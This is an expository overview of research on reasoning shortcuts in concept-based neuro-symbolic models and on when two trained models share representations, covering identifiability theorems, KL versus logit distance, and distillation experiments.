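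The ensemble is useful because most single extractors treat concepts as independent. Suppose the label shows whether two binary digits differ, and the images show 1 and 0. The labels cannot distinguish "1, 0" from "0, 1", so each should get a probability of one half. An extractor that treats the digits as independent gives each digit a one-half probability of being 1, so "1, 1" gets a probability of one quarter even though it implies the wrong label. Emile van Krieken of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, another co-author of the overview, and colleagues proved in 2025 that independence prevents this kind of awareness for most inference layers. Their later method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step. It matched or improved on BEARS in tests of calibration and concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

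BEARS does not correct the concepts, and its extractors can agree on wrong ones if they have all learned the same shortcut.

The 2024 benchmark suite, rsbench, provides tasks with known concepts, from arithmetic to driving, so that researchers can compare the learned concepts with the true ones. It also includes a tool, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. Checking every table by hand is impractical for all but tiny tasks, so the tool writes the conditions as a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count its solutions. It assumes that the network is disentangled, so a network that mixes its inputs may have many shortcuts even when the count is low.

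### When the model learns the rules too

Concept bottleneck models usually learn their inference layer from data, so they can get both the concepts and the rules wrong and still give right answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut in their 2025 NeurIPS paper, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. In their main example, a model sees two digits and must decide whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second number from the first. This always gives the right answer in training, but an even digit followed by an odd one, a pair missing from training, gives −1 instead of 1.

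Since nobody has named the concepts in advance, the definition of "intended semantics" has to allow harmless differences. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming, and its inference layer undoes these changes before applying the right rule. Any other optimal model is a joint shortcut. By the authors' count, a version of the task with the digits 0 to 4 has 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

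The paper also shows that if there are no joint shortcuts, every optimal model has the intended semantics, provided that spreading probability across concepts that imply different labels never makes the inference layer more confident. Many common designs meet this condition. Digit addition has no joint shortcuts when the network processes each digit separately, and most of the models tested on it learned good concepts and rules.

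The sum-parity task was much harder. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pairs, and its label F1 (maximum 1) was 0.99 on familiar pairs but 0.01 on even-odd pairs. Full concept supervision raised F1 on even-odd pairs only to 0.40. Also training the inference layer directly on the true concepts and their labels raised it to 0.97, but the learned rule was still imperfect. Most remedies for ordinary shortcuts barely helped, although contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, did reduce the merging of different digits.

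In this setting, an adapted version of BEARS also lowered the system's label F1 on digit addition from 0.91 to 0.76. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the drop to the design of BEARS, which gives up some accuracy for better-calibrated confidence.

### Can anyone check that a task is safe?

Researchers outside Marconato's group have since studied how hard it is to rule out shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the task as a puzzle in which the rules either determine the meaning of every network output or leave several possibilities. For example, four outputs n₀ to n₃ must stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once, and the rules are

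n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3

Eight assignments satisfy both rules. Adding the rule n₁ = 1 leaves two (the paper gives four, apparently by mistake), so the meanings of n₀ and n₃ are still undetermined.

If two concepts in a task can trade places, the task has a shortcut, as Takemura and colleagues prove. But a task where no two concepts can trade places may still have shortcuts in which three or more concepts rotate. Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large task. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them are also hard.

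Their own program searches for an alternative assignment and, if it finds one, adds rules until only the intended assignment is left. This complements countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts but does not certify that there are none. The theory mostly covers one-to-one assignments, which leaves out shortcuts that merge several concepts into one. These were common in the driving experiment. The program can search for them too, but it needs explicit rules, so it cannot check a model that learns its own rules.

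## When do two trained models represent data in the same way?

Reasoning shortcuts arise because the labels do not determine the concepts. Since 2024 Marconato has also studied this problem in models that have no named concepts, such as language models. He asks how different the internal vectors of two such models can be if the models make the same predictions.

The co-authors on these papers come from research on causality and identifiability. Marconato wrote *All or None* with Weichwald, Gresele and Sébastien Lachapelle of the SAIT AI Lab in Montreal. Lachapelle had helped prove one of the earlier results that the paper extends. According to a note on its first page, apparently about Marconato, the work was done in Copenhagen. Beatrix Nielsen, then at the Technical University of Denmark, and Andrea Dittadi joined for the second paper, after publishing a workshop paper on the same question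 with Gresele in 2024. Simon Buchholz joined for the third. Gresele has a doctorate from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to the University of Copenhagen. Dittadi is also affiliated with the Max Planck Institute, and the Tübingen AI Center supported Buchholz.

### Equal scores from different vectors

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last step uses one vector for the context so far, called the embedding, and one for each possible next token, called the unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the embedding and that token's unembedding. If the embedding is (1, 2) and the unembedding is (3, 1), the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

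Now double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the second, and do the opposite to every token vector. The two vectors become (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5 again. All other scores stay the same too, so the predictions cannot reveal which version is in use. This works for any invertible matrix A, if f(x) is the embedding of context x and g(y) the unembedding of token y:

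f(x) → A f(x), g(y) → A^(−T) g(y)

where A^(−T) is the transpose of A's inverse. Parallel lines stay parallel under such a change. If a flat boundary separates English texts from all others, some flat boundary still does afterwards. But lengths, distances and angles can change. The context vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, but after the rescaling they are (2, 1) and (4, −0.5), about 34 degrees apart. Single coordinates lose their meaning as well, because a rotation can spread the content of one coordinate over many. The disentanglement that GlanceNets aim for would therefore not survive.

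### Properties that all equivalent models share

*All or None* covers every model that turns dot products into probabilities in the usual way:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

GPT-style language models and many image classifiers have this form. The functions f and g can be anything, so a model is limited only by its number of coordinates, d.

Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues, among others, had already proved that under certain conditions two models with the same probabilities can differ only by a matrix A. The proof starts by choosing a reference token y₀ and comparing every other token with it:

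log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The normalizing sum has cancelled, so two models with equal probabilities must have the same right-hand side for every context and token. If d of the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, they give d linear equations for the d coordinates of f(x). Solving them gives f(x) = A f′(x), with the same A for every context.

The diversity condition requires that the difference vectors and the embeddings each span all d dimensions, which takes more than d tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so language models can easily meet the condition.

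Marconato and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise, using a model with only three tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the context vector adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model could bend that coordinate into a wave and still make identical predictions, although no matrix would turn one set of embeddings into the other.

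Their own theorem doesn't need the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of coordinates. It considers only the part of each representation that affects the dot products. The number of dimensions in this part is the model's effective complexity, which is 1 in the three-token example. Two models have the same output distribution exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect these parts, however much the rest of their representations differ.

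The theorem matters for interpretability because researchers keep finding linear patterns in language models. One is relational linearity. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model is linear for this question if, in the directions that matter for the answer,

f(s followed by q) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s, where A_q and a_q depend only on the question. A linear classifier, or probe, can then read the model's answer from the embedding of the text alone, before anybody has asked the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this pattern lies within the part of the representation that affects predictions, either all models with that output distribution have it or none do. The same goes for the linear probe.

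Parallel vectors are more fragile. In many models the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In terms of probabilities, this means that in every context

log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β · log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

for some fixed β. All equivalent models share this equation, but it guarantees parallel vectors only within the part that affects predictions. The full vectors must be parallel only if the models also satisfy the diversity condition and have equal numbers of coordinates.

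In practice the patterns are more regular than the theorem requires. Researchers often find parallel vectors by plotting the directions in which the representations vary most, and large distortions in the irrelevant part would hide the parallel vectors in these plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favors regular solutions. Their result does not establish which explanation is correct, or why the answer for so many properties is "all" rather than "none".

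Two separately trained models also never have exactly the same output distribution. The formula gives every possible text a nonzero probability, but many texts never occur in real data, so even a perfectly trained model could only approximate the data.

### When the predictions are only close

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

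averaged over the inputs x. Standard training in effect minimizes the KL divergence between the data and the model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small value is not enough to make two representations similar.

Their counterexample starts with a classifier whose label vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each image's embedding lies closest to the vector of its most likely label, so the images form one cluster per label. To build the second model, they shuffle the label vectors and move each cluster with its label. Each image has the same most likely label in both models, but the clusters have different neighbors, and for a suitable shuffle no matrix maps one arrangement to the other. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the most likely label. The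 probabilities of the other labels differ between the models, but those labels contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence.

In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. So if each training input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

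Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in real training when they trained the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two coordinates for the representation. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment shows that equally good models can represent data differently but doesn't show this for models with nearly identical outputs. Two coordinates also leave little room for ten classes, which may make different arrangements more likely than in larger models.

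Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares the two models' log-probabilities, after rescaling, and measures how much the differences vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only for ε below 1/(2M). With two coordinates, ε must be below 0.25, but the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55. With a thousand coordinates, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

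They also trained small networks of different widths on an artificial task, with 20 random starts for each width, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer together under the new distance and had more similar representations. This agrees with an earlier observation by Roeder and colleagues that larger models tend toward linearly equivalent solutions, but the theory does not explain this trend.

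### The logit distance

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* replaces this rather complicated distance with a simple one. The logits u(x) are the model's scores for all labels before they become probabilities, shifted so that they add up to zero. The squared distance is the average squared difference between two models' logits:

d_logit² = average over x of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

Two models can have a small KL divergence but a large logit distance. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.9989, 0.001 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.002, but the logit distance is about 3.3, because one unlikely label has become ten times less likely and the other ten times more likely.

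A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. With m coordinates, the paper proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m · μ_m)

where μ_m measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of their m main directions. If one direction hardly varies, the bound becomes weak. A related bound covers concepts. If a linear probe can recover a concept exactly from one model, the error of the best probe on the other model is at most a constant times d_logit².

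The KL divergence can also provide a guarantee if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some τ (itself below 1/3):

d_logit² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

But this has little practical value. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million.

The experiments used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimized the KL divergence, and others the absolute or squared differences between logits. The datasets were Synth, an artificial set with seven classes; CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes; and SUB, a set of computer-generated bird images. Each SUB image also has one of 33 attribute values, such as a crest color, and the researchers trained the teacher to encode these linearly. Each result is an average over 25 students, five for each of five teachers.

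| Data | Student minimizes | Label accuracy | Mean correlation with teacher | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| | Absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
| | Absolute logit difference | 0.49 | 0.77 | – |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.49 | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
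| | Absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the KL students were the best at naming the bird's class, but a linear probe could hardly find the attributes in their embeddings. The probe scored 0.92 on the teacher's embeddings, and guessing would score 0.03. Checking the teacher's concepts is therefore not enough to show that such a student has kept them. Even the logit students lost 17 to 20 points of concept accuracy despite a correlation of 0.99, so important losses can occur even when the average correlation is high.

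However, part of the logit students' advantage may come from easier training rather than the choice of distance, because on Synth and SUB they also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Matching logits can also be a drawback if the teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, because the student then copies the noise. The paper leaves tests on language models to future work, although language models are the most likely to meet its assumptions.

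### Shared structure without shared meaning

All three papers study the last representation before the output. Much interpretability research concerns earlier layers, and extending the theory to them is an open problem. The theorems also assume that both models choose from the same set of tokens or labels, but language models from different developers often divide text into tokens differently.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, avoids the second restriction by comparing outputs instead of internal vectors. For each of ten language models, Picozzi measured how far apart the next-token predictions were for every pair of contexts, and checked whether the models ranked the pairs alike. The mean rank agreement was 0.88 for the predictions, 0.62 for middle-layer vectors and 0.61 for last-layer vectors. An invertible matrix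 can change the distances between vectors without changing any prediction, so the models could still be linearly equivalent despite the lower figures, and raw distances between internal vectors are a poor test of equivalence.

Even if models agreed perfectly, the properties they share might not mean anything to people. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), a representation is statistically identifiable if training leads to consistent results, and structurally identifiable if it also recovers the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability requires extra assumptions about how the data arose. *All or None* omits these by design, so its guarantees are statistical. Marconato and colleagues point out that the step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the step between two other random strings. Every equivalent model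 would then share this pattern, in the sense of their theorem, even though it would correspond to nothing a person could name.

The theorems also permit much larger differences between models than the reordering and renaming allowed for concept-based models. Two representations count as the same if an invertible matrix maps one to the other, so the theorems don't determine which direction represents "red light". A researcher can look for that direction with a probe, but training the probe requires labeled examples of red lights, so concept supervision is still necessary.

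Two representations can share a structure even when its parts have different meanings. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports on small models that learned to add numbers in two languages. The models used closely overlapping sets of directions for the answers in both languages, but which direction stood for which number differed between the languages. Addition alone allows this, because some ways of relabeling the numbers keep every sum correct. Directions were more likely to stand for the same numbers in both languages when the training included relations that ruled out such relabelings, much as a second task can remove a reasoning shortcut.
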